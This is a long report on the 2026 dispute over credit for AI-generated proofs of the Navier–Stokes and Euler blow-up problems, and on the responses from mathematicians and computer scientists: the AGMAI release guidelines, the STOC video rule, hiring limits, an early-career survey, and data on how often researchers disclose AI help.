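- **15 August:** After a year of slow progress, Buckmaster and Alpöge proved that the Euler equations can blow up under a smooth force.
- **22 August:** They finished verifying the proof in Lean and started turning it into something people could read.
- **28 August:** OpenAI began training a new internal model.
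- **1 September:** OpenAI's researchers heard a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium problems, and they started running the new model on all the open ones.
- **3 September:** Buckmaster, who had heard a version of the rumour, told a mathematician at OpenAI that he and Alpöge would soon post results.
- **4 September:** Andrew Curran, who writes about AI, predicted on X that Anthropic would announce a Navier–Stokes solution by Claude.
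- **5 September:** OpenAI's agents finished their Navier–Stokes proof, about 88 hours after the first agents had started.
- **6 September:** OpenAI completed the Lean verification, and Bubeck and a colleague spoke to Buckmaster twice by phone.
- **7 September:** Just before midnight, Buckmaster published the pair's results with a four-page statement about the calls.
- **8 September:** OpenAI announced its proofs, and Bubeck and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, answered Buckmaster on X.
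- **9 September:** Woit proposed that mathematicians demand a full account of how companies get such results.
- **10 September:** OpenAI had still not responded publicly to Thom's posts about his own ChatGPT sessions.

### Two accounts of the same calls

TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* gives Bubeck's version and parts of Buckmaster's. Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) include more of Buckmaster's statement.

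| Point | Buckmaster | OpenAI and Bubeck | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why OpenAI started | It sent the first prompt "after information about our work had reached OpenAI" | It started "after hearing a rumor" that it later connected with the pair | Agreed, except on what the rumour contained |
| Human help | Bubeck's claim of very little human input turned out to be untrue | The model worked "with very little human input" | Contested |
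| Alpöge's name | Bubeck "twice asserted that he wanted Levent removed from authorship" | Bubeck "never ever" asked to remove him from his own work, but said "it would be simpler if Levent was not an Anthropic employee" | Contested |
| "Why would you ruin your career?" | A threat | An "extremely poor choice of words", for which Bubeck apologized | Agreed on the words, contested on the meaning |
| The drafts in Codex | "I asked again, about training, and I did not get an answer" | "No specific user data was accessed", but de-identified data may have helped to improve the models | Outsiders can't check |

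The two accounts of the authorship request may describe the same conversation. Bubeck says they were discussing a new version of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof with Buckmaster as lead author, and that he thought an Anthropic employee should not be an author of OpenAI's work. Buckmaster says the request came up when OpenAI proposed that he alone write up the result. They disagree mainly about whether it was reasonable to exclude Alpöge because of his employer. Bubeck says he couldn't treat Alpöge as an independent academic because Buckmaster and Alpöge had admitted to using internal Anthropic models on their Euler proof. Buckmaster describes the work as a personal collaboration that involved neither employer.

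None of the journals' authorship criteria mentions an author's employer. But the offer to Buckmaster is also hard to justify under them, since he hadn't contributed to OpenAI's proof or even seen it. Bubeck wrote in his first message to Alpöge that "all the academic accolades" would go to the pair. A month earlier, OpenAI had argued that putting human names on a proof its system generated would misrepresent where the proof came from. Buckmaster could have avoided misleading readers by stating in the paper that a model had found the proof, as the spanning tree paper later did, but he would still have been lead author on someone else's solution to the most famous problem in his field.

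OpenAI's own account largely settles the argument about human input. Bubeck says that nobody on the team had research-level expertise in fluid dynamics, so they couldn't have contributed to the mathematics. But the team chose easier problems for the agents to try first. When the agents solved unforced Euler, the team moved others over from the remaining Millennium problems and gave them the Euler solution. It used Codex to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them to the others, and switched to a further trained version of the model along the way. So the "very little human input" in Bubeck's message is plausible for the mathematical ideas, but it leaves out a good deal of management. Bubeck put the cost of running the roughly 10,000 agents at several million dollars.

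OpenAI offered to recognize the pair's priority on 6 September, when it believed they had already solved Navier–Stokes. Buckmaster published his allegations the next day, so TNW was wrong to read the offer as a sign that the company took them seriously. OpenAI now recognizes the pair's priority on forced Euler and claims the Navier–Stokes result for itself.

No independent body has examined the accounts of the calls. Alpöge wasn't on them but later wrote that he had heard part of a loud conversation from the hallway, including an offer of a Millennium Prize if he came off the paper. Nobody else has confirmed that detail, and OpenAI could not have kept such a promise because the Clay Mathematics Institute decides who wins.

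### What the rumour carried

Altman said that OpenAI had tried the problem because of online rumours that Anthropic's models had solved a Millennium problem. OpenAI says it heard such a rumour on 1 September, but Woit (2026) writes in *A Modest Proposal* that the earliest one he could find online was from 4 September.

Elliot Glazer, who runs mathematics at the research group Epoch AI, tried to trace the story that weekend, and eChai Ventures' *The Navier-Stokes Week* (2026) reproduces his posts. He had first heard it third-hand from an OpenAI employee several days earlier, and nobody spreading it could trace it to anyone outside OpenAI. He later learned that the original version was that Claude had proved both Navier–Stokes and the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium problem, to be true.

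If OpenAI's researchers heard only this version, it would have misled them, because "true" would mean that flows always stay smooth, the opposite of what Buckmaster and Alpöge were trying to show. But Woit had heard a different account, in which Alpöge let people at Anthropic know that the pair had nearly solved the problem, and word of this got to OpenAI, possibly with some information about their methods. The economist Kevin Bryan wrote that OpenAI had pursued a path based partly on rumours of a strategy that might work, though he thought it unfair to suggest that the company had trained on the pair's sessions. OpenAI could clarify what happened by saying who told its researchers about the result and what they heard.

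Even a rumour with no mathematics in it can be valuable. Willison compares it to computer security, where hearing that a program has a flaw is now enough for someone to send agents to find it. Until 2026, a mathematician who learned that a rival had solved a problem needed months or years to catch up, and would usually have lost priority by then, but OpenAI needed four days.

Academic conventions offer little guidance on such cases. Researchers don't cite rumours, and starting work on a problem because a competitor is close isn't misconduct. The mathematician Peter Shor, commenting on Woit's post, recalled someone who had mentioned a problem and a general approach to a researcher at another university. That researcher soon posted a similar result, and there was little anyone could do to correct the record.

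### Drafts in Codex

OpenAI's rules for individual accounts allow it to train its models on what people enter into ChatGPT and Codex unless they opt out beforehand. Axios reports that OpenAI doesn't train on enterprise customers' data by default. Buckmaster paid for his group's tools from his research funds, but the public record doesn't show which plan he and Alpöge used or whether they had opted out.

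OpenAI says neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the pair's work before the pair released it. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, added that the model ran on high-security computers without live web access. OpenAI's logs could confirm this. The company is less definite about whether the pair's sessions influenced the model through training. It calls this unlikely but doesn't rule it out, and it may be unable to say more because training leaves no record of a model's sources.

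Buckmaster noticed that OpenAI began training the model on 28 August, after he and Alpöge had their result, and took this as an admission that OpenAI had used data from that period. OpenAI gave the date training started but not how recent the data was. The model could have learned from the Codex sessions, but the date doesn't show that it did.

Buckmaster suspected a connection because OpenAI had reached a singularity through a smooth outside force, a route that he and Alpöge had quietly chosen and that hardly anyone else was trying. But the official problem allows a force, and OpenAI says it gave all four of the problem's options to separate groups of agents. The agents could also read a stored copy of the internet, which probably included Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's papers. Their Euler result needed no outside force, so they couldn't simply have copied it from Buckmaster and Alpöge's forced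 one. Published work and a great deal of computing are enough to explain OpenAI's results, though they don't prove that the drafts played no part.

Alpöge's first impression of the Navier–Stokes proof is harder to assess. It looked to him more like an unpublished proof that he and Buckmaster had than like their published Euler proof. If the unpublished proof was in their Codex sessions, it is the one to compare with OpenAI's. Specialists could do this if Alpöge and Buckmaster published it with its dates. The logs of the agents' work would also help to show how the agents arrived at their version.

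Buckmaster wrote in the statement that he hadn't seen OpenAI's proof and didn't know whether the company had used his data. "I am not accusing anyone of anything," he wrote. Many of the most widely shared summaries left this out.

By early December 2026, no outside party appears to have examined the logs or the training data. OpenAI's changes to its references are the clearest correction so far, and they concern published work, which anyone could check.

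The episode may change how people use these tools. One commenter on Woit's post thought that mathematicians would now need to work as secretly as Andrew Wiles, who spent years on Fermat's Last Theorem without telling his colleagues. Another asked who would buy a product from a company that might compete with them. Users can avoid some of the risk by opting out early or using a business account, but neither protects against a rumour. Axios raises the larger concern that companies selling research tools to scientists can also devote far more computing power to the same problems than their customers can.

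### Woit's proposal and its critics

Woit wants mathematicians to adopt a version of the rules of experimental science, where researchers must publish a description of the experiment along with its result. He argues that people who use AI agents should likewise publish a detailed explanation of how they got a proof along with the proof itself. He wanted to know which agents and training data OpenAI had used, what prompts it gave the agents and when.

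He gives several reasons. Other mathematicians could learn the methods and improve on them, and a dated record would help settle priority disputes. The record would also help journals judge what is worth publishing, because they could treat a theorem produced by typing "solve problem X" differently from one that depended on human insight.

A commenter named Andrew objected that a proof a computer can check is already more reproducible than most mathematics, and that nobody asks people to make their inspiration reproducible. A mathematician might think about a problem for years and then solve it while putting the bins out. Another commenter, Michael Bussmann, asked, "Why do we demand more of an LLM than of our fellow humans?" He argued that if a person published the same proof with the right citations, referees would accept it without asking how the author thought of it.

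Woit replied that he wants mathematicians to understand how these tools produce results so that they can decide how to respond, and that his proposal isn't about reproducibility. That answers Andrew's objection better than it answers Bussmann's, since mathematicians could be just as curious about how people think.

A better reply to Bussmann is that people already have to account for outside help. They cite the papers they used, thank colleagues who made suggestions, and produce letters and dated notes when they dispute priority. Nobody has a log of an idea that simply occurred to them, but a company whose agents exchanged 2.7 million messages about a problem already has one. Asking for that log is more like asking a scientist for a lab notebook than asking them to explain how they had an idea.

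Woit's proposal would be less useful for the dispute that prompted it. OpenAI has already published much of what he asked for, including the dates, the number of agents, the stages of the work and how much text the agents produced. Bubeck also offered to show the pair the human prompts. None of this shows whether the Codex sessions influenced the model, and Woit acknowledges that questions of priority will be hard to settle because they involve the training data. Companies are also least likely to publish training data, since they treat it as a trade secret and may owe their users confidentiality.

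The standard would also apply to Alpöge. One commenter complained that he had announced earlier results obtained with Claude without releasing prompts or transcripts. Another doubted that mathematicians have any leverage over AI companies, although a group formed to advise OpenAI on its mathematics has since called on them to release details of how they get their results.

### When the same model gives two teams the same idea

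In the Navier–Stokes race, one competitor had a model the other couldn't use. Scientific American's *Two research efforts gave AI the same open problem* describes a more amicable case from 2026, involving two teams of cryptographers. They were working on unclonable encryption, which uses the fact that nobody can perfectly copy an unknown quantum state. It aims to encrypt a message so that someone who intercepts the ciphertext can't split it into two versions that both reveal the message to anyone with the key. Earlier schemes were either inefficient or depended on unproven assumptions.

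Seyoon Ragavan, a PhD student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Amit Sahai of UCLA heard the open question at the same institute in Berkeley, and each gave it to OpenAI's newly released GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra. Ragavan let the model work in two-hour stretches, checked its progress and redirected it when necessary. Sahai and Prabhanjan Ananth of the University of California, Santa Barbara, used a system built at UCLA that helps models propose and criticize solutions. Both teams credited the model with the core ideas and submitted their papers to arXiv on the same day, three hours and 18 minutes apart.

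Before either paper was public, Yao-Ting Lin, Ananth's student and Ragavan's friend, realized that the results were the same. He put the authors in touch, and they have discussed merging the papers.

When two people independently make the same discovery, historians usually take it as a sign that the field was ready for it. This coincidence is weaker evidence of that, because both teams put the same question to the same model. Giving priority for a three-hour lead would reward whichever team finished editing first. If the teams merge their papers, they can share credit for their work in posing the question, steering the model and checking the answer.

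The case also shows that disclosing the model's role is not enough to credit everyone. Just before posting, Ananth remembered seeing the model's first construction somewhere. Anne Broadbent of the University of Ottawa, who helped found this line of research, had published essentially the same scheme with colleagues earlier in the year. The new contribution was the proof that the scheme offers the stronger security. Ananth caught the overlap because he knew the literature. Broadbent could see what the model had relied on from her field, and said, "You kind of feel like you gave it on a silver platter."

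Two groups also announced, within a day of each other, results on the Euler equations without an outside force. A few hours after Buckmaster's statement, Anima Anandkumar of the California Institute of Technology said that she and two colleagues had found a stable singularity. They had trained a neural network to produce an approximate solution and used language models mostly to search the literature and write Lean code. Tao noted that they still lacked a rigorous proof of stability, which may take enormous further effort. OpenAI published its complete proof later that day. The two groups used such different methods that nobody has reason to suspect either of borrowing from the other.

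## Making explanation a condition of credit

When two teams can get the same proof from one model within hours, being first to a result shows little more than who asked the model first. In autumn 2026, several groups of mathematicians and computer scientists tried instead to reward researchers for understanding a result well enough to explain it. Some wrote to AI companies, one changed the rules of a major conference, and another proposed new rules for hiring.

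### Solving a problem as a proxy for understanding it

On 11 September 2026, three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, 25 Fields Medalists published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can solve major problems but objected to companies using famous problems as benchmarks, because solving a problem is only a proxy for understanding it, which is mathematicians' real goal. More than 7,200 mathematicians signed within days, according to the Chinese technology outlet DeepTech (*青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研*, 2026).

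Proving a theorem used to be a good proxy for understanding it, because someone who settled a famous conjecture had nearly always spent years on it, knew why the obvious approaches fail, and could teach all this to others. A committee that rewarded the theorem was rewarding the understanding too, without having to test for it. A person who gets the same proof by prompting an AI may understand none of it.

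*Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Collas, 2026) traces the medallists' view to William Thurston, who won the Fields Medal in 1982. Thurston thought mathematicians should ask how they advance human understanding, not how they prove theorems. Collas calls theorems the residue of that work and argues that the profession began rewarding people for them long before anyone trained an AI model.

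In *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026), a survey of graduate students and postdocs, one mathematician compared reading an AI proof to crossing a bridge between two mountain peaks. Every plank is solid, but the traveller has never touched the rock in the valley and doesn't know why the bridge had to go there.

Another respondent called the medallists' statement "stupid and sad" and thought they should have stayed up all night reading the Navier–Stokes proof. People who value understanding above all else should want to read such proofs, but the medallists were complaining about how companies choose and announce problems, and reading one proof would not have changed that.

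### An advisory group and its recommendations

OpenAI responded to the statement by approaching several mathematicians about an external advisory board. The mathematicians agreed with the company to set up an independent body instead, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), and invited others to join. AGMAI has nine members, including Timothy Gowers, Ravi Vakil and the physicist Edward Witten. It offers advice to any AI company whose models are likely to affect mathematics.

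Martin Hairer, a member of the group who also signed the medallists' statement, defended the group in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* (Hairer, 2026). The members take no pay, nobody else joins their conversations, and apart from confidentiality requirements, they have signed nothing that limits what they say in public. The Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton provides legal, technical and press support. Hairer admits that nine people can't represent the profession, and that companies may ignore their advice or use it for publicity. But companies had been announcing major results with "abject levels of scholarship", he writes, and mathematicians who refuse to explain how to do better have little right to complain. Jérôme Buzzi replied in the comments that the companies could easily have hired academic mathematicians if they had cared about academic standards.

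OpenAI set the group's first task, which was to advise the company on how to release results from its internal model. OpenAI had said that the model had produced many significant results but had given no details. AGMAI asked mathematicians for their views and received over 600 replies. It reports that "a clear plurality", which could mean fewer than half, supported the recommendations it published on 29 September.

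AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) first asks companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other scientists can't use. The rest of its advice is for companies that continue. They should release significant results responsibly and as soon as possible, and pay for the work of understanding them. Mathematicians should direct that work, even when a company produced the result.

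The group then separates papers by whether anyone understands them. If a mathematician fully understands a paper and takes responsibility for it, that person should post a preprint, submit it to a journal and give talks, as usual. This applies however the proof came about, so a mathematician who has mastered a model's argument can follow the same route as one who invented an argument. If nobody understands the paper, the company should take five steps:

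1. Search the literature for related ideas and cite the papers that introduced them, even if the model found the ideas independently. Have a model rewrite each proof as a conventional paper with a friendly introduction and precise statements.
2. Deposit results in scholarly repositories that no AI company controls, with permanent identifiers and a record of changes, and ideally with space for comments. Don't use the release as marketing.
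3. Publish the model's name, the prompts, at least a summary of its reasoning, the time it took and the estimated cost.
4. Formalize the proof as far as possible, and state clearly how much of it a computer has checked.
5. Explain how the company came to use AI on each problem. For a large batch, also report how it chose the problems and how many of comparable difficulty the models failed to solve.

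The citation rule would have settled the dispute over Stephen Miller's 2016 sphere-packing argument without anyone having to find out whether OpenAI's model had learned it from his paper. AGMAI concedes that models may not attribute ideas as carefully as a mathematician would, but still expects companies to get as close as they can.

Press releases usually don't show how many attempts failed, and reporting this would change how readers judge the successes. Seven hundred solutions from a thousand attempts would suggest that a model can solve most of the problems it tries, while seven hundred from a hundred thousand would suggest that it occasionally succeeds by luck.

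The disclosures in the third step resemble those Peter Woit asked for earlier in the month, but AGMAI doesn't ask for training data. Andreas Thom and Tristan Buckmaster would not have learned from these disclosures whether their drafts had influenced a model.

AGMAI also wants companies to fund the human work that follows, in proportion to how important and complex the results are. Existing nonprofits would decide who gets the money. In mid-October the Simons Foundation announced a $15 million programme along these lines with OpenAI and Anthropic, covering workshops, checking AI-assisted results and developing norms. DeepTech reports that commenters on Terence Tao's blog thought this was too little. They estimated it would pay for a few dozen two-year postdocs, and thought it would mostly help the companies get their own output checked.

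### More than 700 papers at once

On 6 October, a week after AGMAI's advice, OpenAI released the results in 722 papers. They include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimization problems, even slightly beating the standard approximations is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient way to do it. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction.

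The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM) rejected the whole release the next day. AHM's *Statements* (2026) begins its case with "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." The association accuses OpenAI of claiming legitimacy from AGMAI while ignoring its main request, to stop testing advanced problems on internal models. It calls the release of so many files at once "a demonstration of power" rather than of scholarship, and urges mathematicians to stop working with the company. Tao reposted the statement on his blog, noting that he had used AI to convert the file.

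AHM is right that OpenAI had done what AGMAI asks companies not to do. But the results already existed when AGMAI gave its advice, and the group had asked companies to release such results as soon as possible. Keeping them secret would have been worse for everyone working on the same problems. The company deserves more criticism for how it released them. The papers whose Lean code leaves out the main theorem show why AGMAI wants companies to state exactly what a computer has checked.

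AHM's point about quantity is stronger. An expert who needed a week to understand each paper would take nearly fourteen years to get through the release. OpenAI's models could produce the papers much faster than that, so the companies get publicity immediately and leave the profession to work through the papers.

### The STOC conference asks for a video

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC) is one of the most prestigious of the few conferences where theoretical computer scientists publish their best work. Its 99-member program committee changed the rules for the 2027 meeting after long debates, and describes the changes as experiments. In *Explaining the New Policies*, the committee says AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important problems without understanding the problems or why anyone cares about them.

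The committee expected more submissions than it could discuss properly, because submissions to other conferences had risen by 50% or more in a year. It also expected more mediocre papers from people unfamiliar with the field's standards. It feared that speakers would be unable to answer basic questions about their own results, which would defeat the purpose of meeting.

In *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Lance Fortnow reviewed the rules as they first appeared in the call for papers.

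| Rule | Committee's reason | Fortnow's view |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody may sign more than five submissions | It keeps the number of papers manageable | Understandable, but may hurt students of active advisers |
| All authors are human, and reviewers see their names | Authors should stand behind their work, and reviewers can avoid conflicts of interest | Welcome |
| Submissions are public | Authors will send finished papers, and reviewers can use AI without breaching confidentiality | Some authors may hold papers back or use AI to extend them |
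| An author explains the paper in a video | It shows that the authors understand the result and can present it | Useful, but may disadvantage people who aren't native English speakers |
| Authors and reviewers may use AI and must disclose it | AI can help with research, writing and checking | Every paper should carry a disclosure, even if the authors used no AI |

The call for papers originally required authors to post every submission on arXiv, which would have been awkward for anyone with five papers because arXiv allows only two new ones a month. In the later version, the organizers post the papers themselves. The committee also adopted something close to Fortnow's suggestion on disclosure. The call exempts copy-editing from disclosure, but the committee now suggests that every paper include an "AI methodology" paragraph, even if only to report that the authors used no AI.

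STOC's public list of submissions has 1,665 papers, about twice the number in each of the previous two years and slightly above the 1,200 to 1,600 the committee had expected. The five-paper cap may still have kept out some papers, but it affects only people with more than five, so most of the increase must have come from authors within the limit.

The video requirement most directly makes credit depend on explanation. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* require an author to appear on screen for 20 to 30 minutes and explain the problem, the main ideas and the difficulties. Authors may use AI to prepare the slides or edit the recording, but not to deliver the talk. If no video arrives by the deadline, the committee treats the paper as withdrawn.

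The committee says it mainly evaluates the written paper, and reviewers don't have to watch the video. Yet a reviewer may reject a paper "solely due to the quality of the talk", without considering its technical merits. A correct and important theorem could be rejected because its author explained it badly. The call for papers also lets the committee reject opaquely written papers without a full review, so an author has to explain the result well in both the paper and the talk.

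### Hiring: at most three recent papers

Hiring committees have to judge a whole career, not just the single paper on which a conference can test authors' understanding. *How Will We Judge?* (Fortnow, 2026) quotes a proposal from a group of theory faculty responding to a report by a working group at the Simons Institute in Berkeley. The faculty ask departments to consider at most three works from July 2026 onwards, chosen by the candidate, along with any number of earlier ones. They also want departments to test more thoroughly whether candidates understand those works, for example in a "chalk talk", where the candidate explains the mathematics at a blackboard and answers questions.

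The limit would remove most of the advantage of producing papers in bulk. Fortnow supports it and asks why it took AI to make the field put quality first. He is less hopeful about the other evidence committees use. Theorists' alphabetical bylines don't show what each person contributed. If committees start judging candidates by their AI disclosures, he expects people to word them carefully and perhaps misleadingly. Recommendation letters used to help, but AI now seems to write many of them. He also worries that departments may reward access to the most expensive models.

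Testing understanding takes time that departments may not spend. When Fortnow chaired a department, he asked each candidate to submit one paper for the committee to read, and he isn't sure the committee always read it. He suggests an AI interviewer could check how well candidates understand their work, though he suspects departments would feel uneasy about it.

Any change will affect a weak job market. In *Fall Jobs Post 2026* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow expects the strongest theory students to find good positions and the rest to struggle, because hiring is concentrated at wealthier universities while many others are cutting back.

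Mathematicians in Germany are moving in a similar direction. According to DeepTech, Moritz Kaßmann told the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* that until the end of August universities hired and promoted people mainly for proving a theorem first. He said they should now give more weight to clear explanation, building a community and opening new directions. DeepTech also reports that on 13 November the German Mathematical Society called on the whole profession to create better conditions for young researchers, who face the most pressure from evaluation.

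### What early-career mathematicians told a survey

Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, three doctoral students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), thought that tenured professors and AI companies had dominated the discussion. They ran an anonymous online survey from 17 September to 8 October 2026, which colleagues shared through departmental mailing lists and group chats. They received 268 replies from nearly 60 institutions, mostly in the United States. About 85% of the respondents were graduate students and the rest were postdocs.

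*AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (Romero, 2026) and *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (Radar Digital, 2026) report the main results.

| Question | Negative answer | Positive answer |
|---|---|---|
| Has your chance of staying in academic mathematics changed over the last couple of months? | 70% lower | 9% higher |
| Will AI make it harder or easier to get a tenure-track job? | 76% harder | 7% easier |
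| Has AI changed your motivation to do research? | 77% less motivated | 10% more motivated |
| If you use AI for research, do you enjoy it? | 55% no | 31% yes |

Brandenberger and colleagues call the survey an informal temperature check and warn that their own opinions may have influenced the questions and the groups they contacted. People worried about AI probably also had more reason to reply. The 70% figure includes anyone whose chance of staying fell, so someone who went from 90% to 80% counts the same as someone who had given up. On the other hand, almost everyone answered before OpenAI's October release, and all of them before the Riemann proof.

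"Proof digestion" means using talks, surveys and textbooks to help mathematicians understand a proof that a computer has already checked. In the question most relevant to the reforms, Brandenberger and colleagues asked whether people would still want a career in mathematics if this became its main creative task. According to DeepTech, more than half would not.

This is surprising at first, because respondents most often chose understanding a field deeply and creating or appreciating beauty as their favourite parts of mathematics, ahead of solving problems. The bridge comparison helps to explain it, because its author had learned to understand problems by trying approaches that failed, and expected to learn much less from reading a finished proof. So someone can love understanding mathematics without wanting to spend a career explaining proofs they had no part in finding.

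STOC and the theory faculty ask for much less, since they want people to explain only papers they have signed. AGMAI's plan depends on people willing to study and explain a company's proofs. One respondent doubted that anyone would fund this on a large scale, and suspected that tenured professors had proposed it because they were wondering what they would do themselves. Another asked the survey's authors not to use the word "digestion" at all, because AI companies had introduced it.

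### Whether AI can coach the explanation

An author could ask a model to write the talk as well as the proof. In September 2026, Fortnow thought reviewers would easily spot a script written by AI, and that a fake video of the author would cost too much for now. The price is likely to fall.

Other authors might spend a month asking a model about its proof until they could present the argument in their own words. Reviewers couldn't detect this and would have no reason to object, because the authors would now understand the proof. Similarly, MIT's advice to mathematics students on AI treats it as a breach of academic integrity if they can't explain a coursework solution because they rewrote an AI's answer without understanding it.

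A recording can't show whether an author can respond to questions, though this was the committee's main worry about talks. Someone can memorize a good 20-minute explanation and still be unable to answer when a listener asks what happens without one of the theorem's conditions. A chalk talk tests this much better, but a committee with 1,665 submissions could hardly hold one for each.

Even a perfect chalk talk doesn't show who had the idea. Two candidates might explain the same construction equally well, although one invented it and the other got it from a model. This doesn't matter to a department that cares only about understanding, but one that also wants people who can find new ideas still needs an honest account of where the paper's ideas came from.

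Models may also become better at explaining than most people. AGMAI already expects them to write the friendly introductions, and Rubinstein used three models on his guide to the Riemann proof. Committees that reward well-written survey articles may soon find them as hard to interpret as theorems when assigning credit.

### Who may lose out

STOC had hidden authors' names from reviewers since 2023, but reviewers will now see names and universities and can watch the authors speak. Fortnow worries about unconscious bias as well as language, and hopes reviewers will concentrate on the paper. The committee says it won't judge production quality, and authors can email the chair to ask for an exception to any rule. But reviewers may still reject a paper for a poor talk, and the instructions don't explain how to distinguish a weak grasp of the proof from nerves or a strong accent. Letting authors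 answer written questions instead would solve part of this problem, though they could paste the questions into a chatbot.

AI companies that sign their own papers are also excluded, since all authors must be human. OpenAI could submit its proof of the Unique Games Conjecture only if people signed it and one of them could explain it for 20 minutes. In August the company argued that human names on such a proof would mislead readers.

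The hiring proposal favours people who published before July 2026, because all of their work from before then counts. One survey respondent pointed out that senior researchers had proved their expertise before AI could, and asked how future committees would recognize talent if a model could reproduce the candidate's papers. A student who started a PhD in autumn 2026 will be judged on three papers and an interview, so the interview is especially important.

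Tests of understanding could help people with less money, because a better model can produce more theorems but gives its user less of an advantage in explaining work at a blackboard. Of the survey's respondents who had an AI subscription, 62% paid for it themselves, and DeepTech reports that about 17% of the whole sample paid $200 a month. One respondent feared a "big class struggle" over access to the most powerful models if hiring criteria stay the same.

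### Correct results that nobody understands

Suppose an outsider uses a model to prove an open conjecture and Lean accepts the proof, but the outsider can't follow it. STOC would probably reject the paper, and a hiring committee would learn little from it. If the outsider can't get credit, they have less reason to publish, and other mathematicians may spend years on a question that someone has already answered.

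Publishing a paper that its authors can't explain can also delay other researchers. One survey respondent described a fully AI-generated paper closely related to their own project. The respondent couldn't work out what the main theorem meant, and none of the human authors could explain it. The project had been stuck for several weeks because the respondent had to understand the paper to avoid repeating its work.

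AGMAI deals with this better than STOC does because it separates making a result available from rewarding it. Under its recommendations, a paper that nobody understands gets a permanent identifier so that others can cite it, along with an honest account of what a computer has checked. Commenters can add explanations and missing sources. Kim Morrison and Johan Commelin's idea of a "merely true" library would do something similar for Lean code. A conference has limited time for talks, so it can reasonably require speakers to understand their results, but an archive doesn't have that limit.

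This leaves open who gets credit when somebody finally explains the proof. AGMAI's rule for papers that a human understands would let that person submit the work to a journal and give talks about it. Bachman wants the profession to develop new standards for tenure, and a department could start by counting a good explanation of another person's or a model's proof as one of a candidate's three works.

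## Why researchers disclose or hide AI help

An author who has mastered a model's proof can pass STOC's video test or a chalk talk without mentioning the model. Whether they mention it depends largely on what they expect to lose by admitting the help and how likely anyone is to find out otherwise. Several studies have measured how often researchers declare AI help, and some experiments have tested how people react when someone does.

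### How many papers show AI text and how many declare it

Authors rarely declare AI help when journals ask them to. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, examined 5,114 leading journals in January 2025. About 70% had an AI policy, which nearly always required disclosure. They then estimated the amount of AI text from word patterns in the abstracts of more than five million papers. The estimated amount grew at the same rate in journals with and without a policy.

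Of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and examined in full text, only 76, about 0.1%, disclosed AI help with writing. The rate rose from 0.01% at the start of 2023 to 0.43% two years later, when the estimated share of AI text was still about 40 times the disclosure rate.

The true disclosure rate was probably somewhat higher, because He and Bu looked for declarations only in the methods section and the acknowledgments, and some journals collect them in the cover letter or the submission system. Some policies may also have been too new to affect papers already in the queue. The number of declarations has gradually risen since 2023, which He and Bu suggest may be because policies are encouraging some authors to disclose. But the 76 papers don't show such an effect. Two thirds of them appeared in journals with a policy, which is roughly what we would expect if policies made no difference, since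 about 70% of all the journals had one.

Evanko and Di Natale, in *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, ran a detector on 46,500 abstracts submitted to ten American Association for Cancer Research (AACR) journals from 2021 to 2024. It flagged 23% of the abstracts from 2024 but only 0.22% of those from before ChatGPT, so false alarms explain very little of the rise. AACR requires authors to disclose AI use when they submit, but fewer than 25% did, according to a *Nature* report excerpted in Price's *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews* (2025).

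Later scans found more AI text. The figure in Nature's *Staggering 90% of biomedical papers now show signs of AI help* (2026) is for papers published in December and archived in PubMed, the main index of biomedical research. The detector company unslop (2026) scored the full text of 12,750 arXiv papers and judged about a third of new ones to be machine-written. Its detector could score a paper's abstract below 20% and its full text above 70%, so studies of abstracts alone may miss a good deal of AI text. Earlier, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers*, put AI-modified text at up to 22% in computer science and 9% in mathematics by September 2024.

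All of these detectors measure writing style, so they may flag a paper because a model polished the English of a proof that a mathematician found alone, but they can't detect that a model found the proof if the mathematician wrote it up by hand. Scientists do ask models for ideas. In *Science at the Frontier*, an OpenAI study, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists to ChatGPT. When the scientists were exploring research directions, they often asked it to propose what to investigate. Once they had a specific question, they usually supplied the idea themselves and asked ChatGPT to refine or evaluate it.

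The only way to count the ideas AI contributes is to read what authors say about them, and in mathematics authors have begun to say much more. Abrishami's *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, tracks these acknowledgments on arXiv. For *On AI statements in mathematics papers* (2026), De Bie opened every new preprint posted in two of arXiv's mathematics sections during the week after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement. *Quanta Magazine* gave a later figure in its November article on authorship.

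| When | Papers | Share declaring AI help | Counted by |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | arXiv mathematics preprints | 4% | Abrishami |
| August 2026 | arXiv mathematics preprints | 25%, including 6% that credit AI with a substantial research contribution | Abrishami |
| 14–18 September 2026 | 152 preprints in classical analysis and representation theory | 40%, including 35% that used AI for the mathematics | De Bie |
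| November 2026 | New mathematics papers | About half | *Quanta Magazine* |

The figures come from different samples, so they don't form an exact trend. With 152 papers, chance alone could move De Bie's 40% by about eight points either way. De Bie's 35% covers any mathematical use, such as exploring an approach or checking a proof, so it isn't comparable with Abrishami's 6%. But disclosure in mathematics clearly rose a lot within a few months.

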